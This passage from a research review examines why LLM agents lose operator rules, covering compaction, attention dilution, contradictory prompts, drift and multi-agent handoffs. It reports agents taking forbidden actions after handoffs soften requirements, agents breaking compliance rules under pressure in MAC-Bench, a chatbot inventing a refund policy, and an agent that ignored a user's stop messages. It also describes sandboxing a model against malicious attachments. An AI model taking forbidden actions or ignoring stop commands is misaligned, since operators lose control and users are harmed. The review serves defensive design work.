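Ordinary code can prevent most of this loss by keeping the rules outside the history and reinserting them word for word after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning. It added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% in all seven models, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect instructions from the user's messages into a separate list, which preserved more than 90% of the instructions.

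*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rewriting the context, rather than shortening it, causes the loss. One of its reasons is that replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising on a programming test, but that test measured how many tasks were solved, not whether rules survived. Pinning adds little enough overhead to use for every rule outside the system prompt, but the model can still break a rule it has been shown, as the agents did when they recovered the lost file.

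### A mail system with few ways out

*MERIDIAN* (Chen and Yang, 2026) describes a small working system built on the assumption that the model will sometimes ignore its instructions. Yang made a private website for his partner, whose time zone is thirteen hours ahead of his. She can send him requests with files attached, and while he sleeps, scripts on his laptop use language models to prepare the answers.

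Ordinary code first checks that a message came from the website. A model on the laptop then sorts the request, and anything outside an agreed scope waits for Yang. If the request passes, a more capable hosted model works on it with a short list of permissions. It can read and write only in the folder for that request. It can run only one script, which accepts exactly two arguments, an existing page and an output document, and refuses any file outside two fixed directories. The model has no tool for sending mail or using the network.

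Separate code sends the finished document to an address set in a configuration file, so nothing in the request or the model's output can change the recipient. The code sends at most six answers a day automatically and leaves the rest for Yang to confirm. It sends nothing if the model has left a marker in the folder to indicate that a person is needed.

The marker depends on the model's judgement, but the other limits don't. If a malicious attachment led the model to try to email the files to a stranger, the model would have no way to do it. It could still write a bad answer, which the code would send to the one permitted recipient. A bank could copy much of this design by letting the model draft a letter while ordinary code takes the address from the customer's record.

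Permissions also need testing. Contrary to its documentation, an earlier version of the system let the model read files anywhere on the disk, and Yang restricted this only after a test revealed it. There is little evidence that the whole system works. Chen and Yang tested its parts by hand and wrote no automated tests for the answering scripts. On its first evening, the system held back one request that was out of scope and answered another in under two minutes.

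### Words and judgement

Critics of software enforcement object that it blocks an assistant's actions but not its words. An assistant told never to promise a refund or ask for a PIN can do either without calling a tool. A limit on payments would not have stopped the chatbot whose invented refund policy ended up before a tribunal, because the harm came from what the chatbot wrote.

Many business rules also need judgement. Code can check whether a refund is below £50, but not whether the customer has a good reason for it. Even permission is hard for code to recognise. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that a user who writes "go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed" has clearly agreed, but a check for "yes" or "confirm" would miss it. Yue may have had the same problem when she sent messages such as "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", because readers told her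 that OpenClaw has a built-in command triggered by a plain "stop".

Writing the checks also takes work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think a small team can write them for a limited set of tools, but a company with hundreds of tools would need experts to decide what each tool requires.

One reply is that software can often check for a record of a person's judgement instead of making the judgement itself. The payment system can check that an employee has approved a refund without deciding whether the customer deserves it. If 5% of the bank's 2,000 daily refund conversations need a decision and each decision takes three minutes, employees would spend five hours a day on them. The bank may accept this use of staff time for refunds but not for questions about opening hours.

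The bank can also use code to insert the most sensitive sentences. When a customer asks about a refund, the application could look up the refund's status and insert a fixed sentence, while the model writes the rest of the reply. The model might still add a promise, so a rule about wording has to stay in the prompt or be enforced by a separate model that checks replies.

Even a rule that software enforces completely may require some instruction to the assistant. If the assistant doesn't know about the £50 limit, it may tell a customer that £80 is on its way before the payment system refuses. The bank can avoid this by having the assistant attempt the payment before it replies. The refusal message can then include any instruction the assistant needs, such as to tell the customer that an employee will decide, so the assistant reads it only when it applies.

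## Why instructions are lost

Software can enforce a refund limit even if nobody knows why the model ignored it. But the bank still relies on the model to follow most of its rules, such as those about tone, wording and when to offer a call with a person. To make the model follow these rules more reliably, the bank needs to know why the model misses them.

Suppose the assistant keeps leaving out the case number. If the prompt contains too many rules, the bank should cut some or divide them among several prompts. If another rule forbids reference numbers in messages to customers, the bank has to edit one of the two conflicting rules, because cutting unrelated ones won't help. If the assistant includes the number at first but stops after thirty messages, the bank should repeat the rule later in the conversation. The wrong remedy can do harm, because repeating one of two contradictory rules makes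 the prompt longer and leaves the contradiction in place.

Experiments provide good evidence that models lose instructions in all three situations, but what happens inside the model is much less clear. The most popular explanation is that each instruction gets too little of the model's attention, but few researchers have tested this directly.

### Attention as shares of a fixed total

Attention is the step in which a language model draws on earlier tokens to work out the next one. The model gives each earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights:

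$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Attention weights always add up to one, so new text takes some weight away from earlier text. The model calculates these weights separately in many parallel units, called attention heads, in each layer.

Suppose each of the bank's forty rules is 30 tokens long, for a total of 1,200 tokens. The table gives one rule's share of attention. In the third column, every token has the same score. In the fourth, the rule's tokens score 3 points higher than the rest, which gives each of them about 20 times the weight of a token outside the rule.

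| Text in the context | Tokens | Rule's share, equal scores | Rule's share, higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten rules | 300 | 10% | 69% |
| forty rules | 1,200 | 2.5% | 34% |
| forty rules and a short conversation | 2,200 | 1.4% | 22% |
| forty rules and a long conversation | 11,200 | 0.27% | 5.1% |

The share falls in both columns, but a model can offset much of this by scoring relevant text higher. With higher scores, the rule has a larger share among 11,200 tokens than it would have with equal scores among 1,200. A long context therefore doesn't have to cause instruction loss.

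The equal-score column also shows why the remedy depends on the cause. At the start of a conversation, deleting thirty rules raises each remaining rule's share from 2.5% to 10%. After 10,000 tokens of conversation, the same deletion raises each share only from 0.27% to 0.29%, while repeating a rule once raises that rule's share to 0.53%.

Models seem to make more errors when they have more things to keep track of, even if the text gets no longer. Kutomanov describes a 2025 experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of updates to named values and then had to give the latest value for each name. With the length of the text held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two names but was right less than 5% of the time with 46. Length alone can also worsen reasoning. When Levy and colleagues varied only the length of the input in 2024, models began to reason worse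 at about 3,000 tokens. Neither experiment used rules in a system prompt.

The closest thing to a direct test of attention's role is work by Lv and colleagues, cited by Vasileva, in which redirecting a model's attention recovered much of its lost performance. This is better evidence than attention and compliance falling together, because the researchers changed the attention themselves. However, extra attention might help a model follow a rule even if something else had caused it to miss the rule.

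### The car wash question

An instruction that works when an operator tests it in a short prompt may work less well in the full one. Jo (2026) tested this in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* by asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but many models recommend walking.

Jo's ten-line prompt tells the model to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer in all 100 trials with this prompt. Jo then tried the system prompt of InterviewMate, a job interview coaching product. That prompt contains the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

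Jo suggests that the four steps had to compete with the other instructions for attention, but did not test this. The paper puts more emphasis on a conflict between the four steps and the instruction "Lead with specifics" in InterviewMate's prompt, which may cause the model to answer before it reasons. In one manual test, the model first recommended walking, then went through the four steps and found that the car had to be driven there.

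The trials give this explanation only limited support. If the model usually reasoned correctly but too late, many of the failed replies would mention that the car has to be at the car wash. Jo's scoring program found this point in none of the 20 replies for the first profile and in seven for the second, and two of those seven passed. So the program found at most five failed replies, out of 34, that fit the pattern. In the other 29, it found no sign that the model had noticed the problem, though it searched for fixed phrases and may have missed other wordings. Answering first may have led the model to skip the reasoning steps, or InterviewMate's guideline of 30 to 60 words may have left too little room for them.

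Comparing the two prompts can't settle the matter because they differ in too many ways. The long one also has the model play a job candidate and gives it a detailed career history. Jo could test the explanation by removing only "Lead with specifics" from the long prompt, or by adding fifty harmless lines to the short one. Jo proposes moving the four steps to the end of the prompt. If the model still fails, a conflict is a more likely cause than the steps' position.

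This result comes from one question put to one model with its extended reasoning turned off, so the size of the drop may differ with other prompts. The bank still has good reason to test each new rule inside its full prompt.

### A format rule and an arithmetic problem

A model may also miss a rule because it has other tasks to do in the same reply. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models 90 requests, each with a formatting rule, such as writing entirely in capitals or ending with a set phrase. Mittal then added unrelated tasks to the same requests and used a program to check whether the replies still followed the rule.

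| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| one trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| one arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| a news article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the reply or its overall form. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points, as did Llama's compliance with a rule to write in JSON. Compliance with bans on particular words hardly fell. These figures are rough because they are based on only six requests for each type of rule.

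Mittal hypothesizes that the model's internal state fills up with the task, so the rule has less influence by the time the model reaches the end of its reply. A simpler explanation is that some of the requests were ambiguous. The rule was part of the original request, and the new task came after it, introduced by "Additionally". A model told to end an essay with a set phrase might reasonably put the phrase at the end of the essay and then solve the arithmetic problem. The program would count this as a failure because the phrase no longer ends the reply. The ambiguity matters less when the rule bans a word, because the solution to an arithmetic problem is unlikely to contain that word. Ambiguity could explain at least part of the difference between the two kinds of rule.

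Mittal also emphasised the rule at the top of the request and added a reminder at the end, and compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But this version left out the original writing task, so the models also had less to do. With one arithmetic problem, replies averaged 317 tokens instead of 624. In a separate experiment with one to five rules, Mittal changed only the reminder. It raised the share of replies that followed every rule by 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points on average, and lowered it by 20 points in one combination. A general reminder to follow all the rules therefore seems to help little within a single reply, though each combination had only ten requests.

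Format rules can also make the model worse at the task. Adding a format rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy on single arithmetic problems from 93.3% to 85.9%, and Llama's from 94.4% to 83.3%. Mittal's abstract reports a much larger drop for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but that comparison also increases the number of problems from one to three. Even the smaller drop would be a reason for the bank to remove format rules that customers don't need.

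### First, middle and last place

Operators often hear the advice to put important instructions at the beginning or end of a prompt, because models neglect the middle. The advice goes back to *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues. As Kutomanov describes it, they had models answer questions from a set of documents and varied the position of the document that contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and noticeably lower when it was in the middle.

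Tests with rules don't show the same pattern. In Jaroslawicz and colleagues' keyword test, models missed early and late rules about equally often when there were few rules. As the list grew, they missed late rules more often than early ones, and the gap was widest at 150 to 200 rules. It closed with the longest lists, where models missed rules throughout. Vasileva used no more than twelve rules and found that their order had almost no effect.

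These results mostly fit together. Finding one fact in a pile of documents differs from following every rule in a list, so a weakness in the middle need not appear in both. Vasileva's result agrees with the keyword test for the small numbers of rules she used. Averaging across models can also hide the effect of order. Kutomanov describes a test with lists of three to 20 required words in which GPT-4 was more likely to include the early words and Llama 3 8B the late ones. An average over two such models could show no effect.

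The bank's forty rules are closer in number to Vasileva's twelve than to 150, so their order probably matters little. The bank can check this by shuffling the rules and rerunning its tests, which takes very little effort.

### Contradictions in a long prompt

A rule in a good position can still fail if another rule contradicts it. Mason looked for such cases in the 1,490-line prompt of Claude Code. He split it into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and by whether it requires, forbids or advises something. He then compared blocks on the same topic and found 21 places where instructions interfere with each other:

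- Four are direct contradictions, in which general instructions require the agent to use its task-list tool and instructions for particular jobs forbid it.
- Thirteen are overlaps, in which the prompt states the same rule in two or three places with small differences in wording.
- Two leave the priority unclear, for example between general advice to run steps in parallel and a job that needs a fixed order.
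- Two are hidden dependencies. In planning mode, for instance, the agent can't use its file-editing tools, while a general rule forbids the obvious alternative.

Mason judged that a simple program could detect 20 of the 21 problems without a language model, by finding blocks on the same topic and comparing what they require or forbid. The exception was the problem with planning mode, because detecting it takes some understanding of how the rules work together. Most of the 780 pairs among the bank's forty rules concern different topics, so a similar program might leave an employee only a few dozen pairs to read.

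In October 2026, Mason corrected the paper's account of a second method, in which a series of language models read three companies' prompts and reported 152 findings. The first version said that people had reviewed all the findings and that different models had confirmed them. But Mason had recorded no human verdicts, and each model had instructions not to repeat earlier models' findings. The corrections don't affect the 21 cases in Claude Code's prompt, though nobody else has checked Mason's labels for those.

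Mason analysed the text but didn't run the agent, so it is unknown how often these contradictions cause Claude Code to break a rule.

### Whether models report conflicts

Contradictions would be easy to repair if the model pointed them out. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this by adding constraints that contradicted existing ones to 100 detailed writing requests. One request asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten.

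Strong models recognised most conflicts when asked about them directly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on a measure that combines how many conflicts a model finds with how many of the conflicts it reports are real. But models seldom mentioned a conflict when asked to write the text. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned conflicts more often than the other five models in this part of the study, but still in only 45% of cases.

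Mason argues that the same agent can't both detect a conflict and resolve it. Results from He et al. suggest that one model can do both if detection is a separate task. The bank should therefore have a model check the prompt for conflicts before customers use the assistant. Raising a conflict during a conversation would help little, since the customer can't edit the bank's rules.

Instructing the model to report conflicts as it works can make it ask many needless questions. With such an instruction, GPT-4o asked for clarification in 96% of requests that contained a conflict, up from 1%, but also in 40% of requests that contained none. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification in 22% of requests without a conflict.

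Order can matter for two contradictory rules even when it makes little difference to the rest. He and colleagues also changed the order of conflicting constraints about content, keywords and phrases, and found that models were more likely to follow whichever came later. If this also holds for system prompts, which the study didn't test, an employee who adds a rule at the end of the bank's prompt may disable an older one without noticing.

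### Drift between two chatbots

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known explanation of why models gradually stop following instructions. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. To see whether a copy still followed its prompt in a given round, they replaced the other copy's message with a test question and had a program score the reply.

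Average compliance across 200 conversations gradually declined. The model also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, although it had seen only that chatbot's replies. The model was apparently treating the conversation as an example to imitate.

Li and colleagues then measured attention in the smaller Llama 2 7B. In the attention head they present, the share of attention going to the system prompt stayed nearly constant during each reply and dropped sharply between turns. They call this attention decay. The pattern doesn't match simple dilution, because if every token had an equal attention score, the share would shrink a little with each new token, whether it came from the user or the model.

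They acknowledge that these measurements show only that attention and compliance decline together. They also propose split-softmax, a method that increases the model's attention to the system prompt as it writes. In their tests, it balanced compliance and general performance better than two other methods did. This suggests that extra attention helps, but not that the loss of attention caused the drift.

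### How fast the prompt's influence decays

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the decay inside small models. The title refers to the idea in physics that a black hole keeps almost no trace of what formed it. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, in some cases only one word apart, and followed both with the same text by a human author. Any difference that remained in the model's internal state had to come from the prompts. It shrank roughly as a power of the distance $t$, the number of tokens since the prompt:

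$$\text{difference}(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}.$$

In trained models, $\alpha$ was between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers, so the difference fell to between 62% and 68% of its previous value each time the distance doubled. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference after 1,024 tokens is 8% of what it was after 16. Most of the decay happens early, so adding a thousand tokens has much less effect when the conversation is already long.

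Untrained networks also showed a power-law decay, so the decay can't come only from patterns in the training text. The prompt's influence faded more slowly in these networks, with $\alpha$ between about 0.2 and 0.5.

Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the difference must eventually shrink almost as fast as $1/t$. For a prompt of $P$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers, the upper limit is

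$$\text{difference}(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t},$$

where $C$ depends on the model but not on $P$ or $t$.

This limit is far too loose to be useful for real conversations. The proof must cover models that give the prompt very high scores and all other text very low ones. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores is $\Delta$, one token can receive $e^{\Delta}$ times the weight of another, so the limit is informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$. In a trained 160-million-parameter model, Xiang found a typical gap of 17 to 18 in some of the early layers, which makes $e^{\Delta}$ more than ten million. For the bank's 1,200-token prompt, the limit would be informative only in a conversation much longer than 12 billion tokens. The measured decay is therefore an observation about these models and doesn't follow from the theorem.

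A smaller internal difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model breaks more rules, either. Xiang used the same text after both prompts, so the measurements leave out any influence a prompt has through the model's own replies. If an assistant has written in French for twenty turns, those replies make it more likely to continue in French, even if the prompt itself has little effect by then. A ban on promising refunds may lack this support, because replies that obey it don't show that the ban exists.

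### The cost of boosting attention

Xiang also raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to cancel out the dilution. This stopped the decay in a model at an early stage of training, which is fairly strong evidence that dilution caused the decay in that model.

A milder boost made models follow instructions more often, but it also made them slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and they began to repeat the instruction in their output. For example, a bank's assistant might recite its refund rule to a customer who had asked about a refund.

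In conversations with several turns, a boost to the prompt's attention that grew with the length of the text worked no better than a constant boost of the same average size. If instructions were lost mainly because attention was increasingly diluted, the growing boost should have worked better. More attention to the prompt seems to help in general, so the improvement doesn't show that attention had decayed too far. Xiang's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and a bank that rents a model through an API usually can't change its attention scores.

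### Fifty turns with changing rules

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) studied fading in more recent models. They took constraints on style, language and format, such as a ban on pronouns, from real conversations and gave them to simulated users who asked everyday questions for 50 turns. They tested ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A reply counted as correct only if it met every constraint then in force.

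| When the user gives the constraints | Average fall in accuracy from first to last turn |
|---|---|
| one in the first turn | 26% |
| three in the first turn | 38% |
| one in the first turn and two more later | 63% |
| a random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% |

Kutomanov reports a fall of just over 11% for a single constraint, and this figure appears to be the result for Gemini, the best of the eleven models.

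Some of the average decline may be due to deletion. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest text, which would have included the constraints from the first turn. Deletion can't explain the result for the random mixture, because the constraints in force were never more than 15 turns old. It is also unlikely to explain Gemini's results, since its window is probably long enough for the whole conversation. Gemini still lost 25% when it received three constraints at once and 40% when the user added them over time.

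The judging model doesn't seem to have caused the decline either. When tested on answers whose correctness was known, it rejected 11.5% of those that met the constraint and accepted 0.7% of those that broke it. A judge this strict understates accuracy, but it should do so as much in the first turn as in the last.

When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A model can therefore follow a rule late in a long conversation if the rule is recent. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start of the conversation, so the older text still has some effect.

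The bank, however, would be repeating an existing rule rather than replacing it with a new one. Kutomanov describes a test closer to the bank's case, MMMT-IF, in which models answered questions about images for up to 20 turns while format requirements accumulated. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models followed by 22.3 points on average. The evidence for repetition is therefore much stronger in long conversations than in Mittal's single replies.

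Keeping the rules together also seems to matter. In Canaverde and colleagues' test, models did worse when three constraints arrived five turns apart than when all three came at the start. The spaced constraints were newer on average, which suggests that age is not the only problem. The researchers suggest that models have trouble retaining earlier constraints or combining them with later ones. The bank should repeat its important rules as one complete list instead of scattering reminders through the conversation. However, the test used constraints from users, and models may retain rules in a system prompt better.

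### An experiment to separate the causes

Most of these studies changed one condition and observed the effect on compliance, so they provide evidence that these conditions cause instruction loss. They provide much weaker evidence for the proposed mechanisms.

| Cause | Shown by changing it | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| too many rules | models follow each rule less often as researchers add others | how much is due to attention and how much to a harder task |
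| position | the effect of order varies with the model and the number of rules | an effect at the bank's forty rules |
| contradiction | adding a conflicting constraint reduces compliance with the original | how often contradictions in deployed prompts cause failures |
| fading | recent or repeated rules do better in long conversations | that falling attention is the reason |

The bank could separate these causes by choosing ten rules that a program can check and testing them with the same model and customer messages in three versions of the prompt. The first would contain only the ten rules. The second would add thirty rules that don't apply to the messages. The third would instead add the same amount of text without instructions, such as a history of the bank. If the thirty rules make the model break the original ten more often than the added text does, the number of rules matters and not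 just the length of the prompt. If both additions increase violations equally, the bank should shorten the prompt, whether or not the text it removes contains rules.

Another version would change one of the thirty rules so that it contradicts one of the ten. If compliance falls only for the contradicted rule, the bank can fix the problem by editing. If compliance falls for all ten, the contradiction also interferes with unrelated rules.

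To measure fading, the bank would ask the same questions at the start of a conversation and after thirty turns, with and without repeating the list of rules. It would also have to check that the original rules are still in the context.

The experiment can be small. The bank needs about 370 checks of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop like Claude Sonnet 5's in Eliav's test, from 99.4% to 96.5% per rule. With ten rules in each reply, that is 37 replies per version if misses are independent. Misses tend to occur together, so a few hundred replies would be safer.

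Testing the attention explanation would require an open model whose attention scores researchers can change. In the version with forty rules, they could raise the share of attention going to the ten tested rules to what it was when those rules stood alone. If compliance then returned to its earlier level, dilution would be a good explanation of the loss. As a control, they should raise the attention going to some irrelevant text by the same amount, to check that the improvement doesn't come from changing attention scores in general.

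## Whether rules survive when work passes between models

Splitting the bank's forty rules among several models leaves each with fewer to follow, but the models then have to pass information to each other. In many such systems, a model finishes its part by writing a handoff, a message that is all the next model receives of the earlier work. A model can therefore break a rule it was given because the handoff left out the fact that made the rule apply.

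*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) expresses the trade-off formally. It compares a model that starts a piece of work from a summary with one that starts from all the earlier material. Let $G_M$ and $G_H$ be their expected losses, where a higher loss means more failures. Let $A$ be the loss that the summary avoids by being shorter, and $h$ the "handoff tax", the harm that length doesn't explain. Then

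$$G_M - G_H = h - A,$$

so the summary is better when $A$ is larger than $h$. This follows from how the paper defines $h$, and the size of the two terms has to come from experiments.

The bank can make a rough estimate from the earlier example of a router and specialists. Suppose the router makes no mistakes, but one of the ten applicable rules depends on a fact that must come from another model, and the specialist always breaks that rule without it. A missing fact spoils a reply as a routing error did, so the threshold is the same. Dividing the work produces more clean replies only if the fact arrives more than 82% of the time. If two rules depend on two separate facts, each fact has to arrive more than 90% of the time.

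### A hundred bank compliance cases

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) measured how often facts reach the next model when work is handed over. In their test, Fiducia-bench, a language model acts as an analyst at a retail bank, checking who customers are and looking for signs of money laundering. The 100 cases are variants of five scenarios, with different countries, amounts and ownership shares. A small change can reverse the right decision, for example when a holding company's stake falls from 26% to 24%.

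Li and Wang compared three layouts. In the first, one model handled the whole case. In the second, three models in sequence handled intake, research and the decision, and each received only the previous model's summary. In the third, a coordinator gave assignments to assistants with limited tools and received only their written reports. Every model had the bank's full policy in its prompt, so a handoff could lose facts about the customer but not the rules.

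The table covers cases where a fact had to cross two handoffs in the divided layouts. It shows how many of the facts a model discovered were then lost, judged by whether certain keywords were still present after the handoffs.

| Layout | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0 of 16 (0%) | 0 of 27 (0%) |
| Chain of three | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Coordinator with assistants | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

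Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, delivered 44% of facts through the chain and 15% through the coordinator, both far below the 82% the bank in the example above would need. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini delivered 97% and 94%, so the bank would still gain by dividing the work. So the model that writes the handoffs may matter more than the layout.

### A hidden owner and a false match

Two of the scenarios go wrong in opposite directions. In one, a business has a part-owner the bank doesn't yet know about. The model has to identify this owner, screen them and escalate the case for further review. With the coordinator layout, Qwen discovered the relevant fact in 10 of 25 cases but lost it in eight of those, so the owner went unscreened and the case wasn't escalated.

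In the other, the customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public position brings a higher risk of corruption. The date of birth and nationality don't match, so they are different people, and the policy forbids escalation. Qwen found the mismatch in 16 of 25 cases but failed to pass it on in 14 of those. The coordinator saw an unresolved name match and escalated the case.

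Telling the coordinator to be more careful would catch some hidden owners, but it would also cause more false alarms. In both scenarios the coordinator made a reasonable decision from an incomplete report, so the bank would have to store every handoff to find where the mistake began.

### How much the percentages can support

The samples are small, and one loss in 18 is compatible with a true loss rate of about 26%, which would put gpt-4.1-mini's coordinator below the bank's threshold. The 26 facts behind the 85% figure all come from variants of the two scenarios above, so they are less informative than 26 unrelated cases. A summary that conveyed a fact in unexpected words may also have counted as a loss.

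A bigger problem is that only 8 of 596 runs completed the task with the right decision about escalation and no critical violation. In each group of roughly 100 runs, between 37 and 54 stopped before the work was complete. The single model failed nearly as often as the others, so Fiducia-bench provides very little evidence that dividing the work made the final decisions worse, though it does provide good evidence that handoffs lose facts.

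The single model's zero is also true by definition, because it has no handoffs. It can still overlook a fact in its own context, but the table wouldn't include that error. In a long conversation, it may also have to work from a compacted history, which is much like working from another model's handoff.

The number of facts that reach the decision also depends on how many each layout discovers. With gpt-4.1-mini, 27 facts reached the decision in the single-model layout, 29 in the chain and 17 with the coordinator. The coordinator's total was lower almost entirely because it discovered fewer facts. With Qwen, the coordinator discovered more facts than the single model did, 26 against 16, but only four of them reached the decision.

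Neither model was at the frontier when Li and Wang published their results, and Li and Wang acknowledge that better instructions for writing handoffs might reduce the losses. The results are a good reason to test handoffs, but they don't reliably indicate how much a current model would lose.

### Four layouts under pressure

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well whole systems comply with rules. Its test, MAC-Bench, checks a record of everything the agents did against 847 rules drawn from data protection laws, security standards and similar sources. The tasks pressure the agents to break the rules, for example with an urgent request from a chief executive. The table shows results for GPT-4o in four software frameworks.

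| Layout | Framework | Tasks completed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | ReAct | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| Coordinator with assistants | AutoGen | 96.8% | 38.5% |
| Fixed roles and procedures | MetaGPT | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| Agents that debate decisions | ChatDev | 89.1% | 70.3% |

The compliance score gives serious violations more weight, so 72.1% doesn't mean that 72.1% of runs were free of violations.

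Zhao and colleagues attribute AutoGen's low score to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. One agent writes a database query and another combines the results, but no agent checks the whole job against the policy. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. A direct test would keep AutoGen's layout and, in some runs, tell one agent that it alone is responsible for compliance.

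The number of agents alone can't explain the results. The three multi-agent layouts range from 38.5% to 70.3%, and the best is only 1.8 points behind the single agent. Each framework also kept its own prompts, roles and order of work. ReAct, for instance, has the model reason before each action, which might improve compliance in any layout. AutoGen differs from ReAct in its instructions, what each agent sees and who makes the decision, so the comparison can't show which of these differences caused the 33.6-point gap.

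Lost rules are probably not the main cause either. Zhao and colleagues put the same compliance charter into every framework's system prompts, and they describe models running in AutoGen as performing nearly perfectly without pressure. If AutoGen's handoffs regularly lost the rules, compliance should have been poor without pressure too. AutoGen also completed the most tasks, so its agents may have been more likely to break a rule when doing so helped complete a task.

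### Requirements that turn into advice

A handoff can damage requirements as well as facts. The next model may receive a requirement in a form that no longer stops it from acting. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer notices that nobody has approved sharing a document with an outside company. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality to complete afterwards. The next model acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

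Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such trials with six model configurations, and in every one the reviewer had correctly identified the problem. Handoffs that passed on the approval problem without making clear who was responsible for it weakened the requirement in 76.7% of trials, and the next model chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated compression weakened the requirement in 97.2% of trials but led to a forbidden action in only 31.9%. When the handoff included the original requirement directly, no trial ended in a forbidden action.

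The experiment made forbidden actions more likely than they might be in practice. It told the last model to obey an explicit block but proceed despite a caveat, so a model that followed these instructions would often take the forbidden action once the handoff had softened the wording. How often handoffs weakened the requirement is therefore more informative than how often models took forbidden actions.

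Summaries also seem to drop restrictions on information more readily than the information itself. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 workplace scenarios in which a sensitive detail came with a restriction, such as "for the coordinator only". They scored each restriction from 0 if it disappeared to 1 if it stayed intact. The average was about 0.80 in summaries with no length limit and 0.57 in summaries of at most 25 words, while the facts the next model needed survived almost completely in both.

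Models revealed the sensitive detail much less often when the restriction was explicit. With a vague restriction, such as "use discretion", GPT-5-mini revealed it in 73% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 50%. With an explicit one, every model tested revealed it in fewer than 15%. The bank should therefore write "do not promise a refund" in a handoff rather than "be careful about refunds".

However, one model that had the original conversation with all its restrictions leaked more often than a model that received a handoff with clear limits, so these results don't favour keeping the work in a single model. A handoff can protect information by leaving it out, so that a customer can't coax it out of the receiving model.

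### Fixed fields

One remedy is to replace unstructured summaries with a form. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes separate fields for verified facts, unverified hypotheses, known limits of the evidence, and the name of whoever is responsible for the decision. In the false match, the assistant would enter the different date of birth as a verified fact. Code can reject a form with an empty field, but it can't detect whether the assistant has left out the most important fact.

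Sun and colleagues added four accurate fields to 64 handoffs, most of them damaged: a label saying that work must stop, the condition still to meet, who can resolve it, and what the next model may do instead. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0%. Leaving out the stop label raised them to 7.0%, while leaving out any other single field had no effect. However, the researchers filled in the fields from the correct record, and a deployed system would usually rely on a model to do this.

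Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested what happens when a model fills in the form. One model reads a request with two mandatory requirements and writes a handoff. Two others each propose part of a plan, and a fourth combines the parts into a decision. The handoff is either free text, labelled fields in JSON, or a list that gives each requirement as both an exact quotation and a formula that code can check. If the decision breaks a formula, the model gets one chance to correct it. If the corrected decision still breaks a formula, the system stops without acting on it. The table gives results for runs without an attacker.

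| Model | Handoff | Decision met every requirement | Decision broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | labelled fields | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | checked list | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | labelled fields | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | checked list | 63.9% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| gemma-4-12b | labelled fields | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
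| gemma-4-12b | checked list | 77.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Labelled fields alone helped Qwen3-8B only slightly. They helped more when another model shortened the handoff to 120 words. Violations then rose to 75.0% with free text but stayed at 56.2% with fields.

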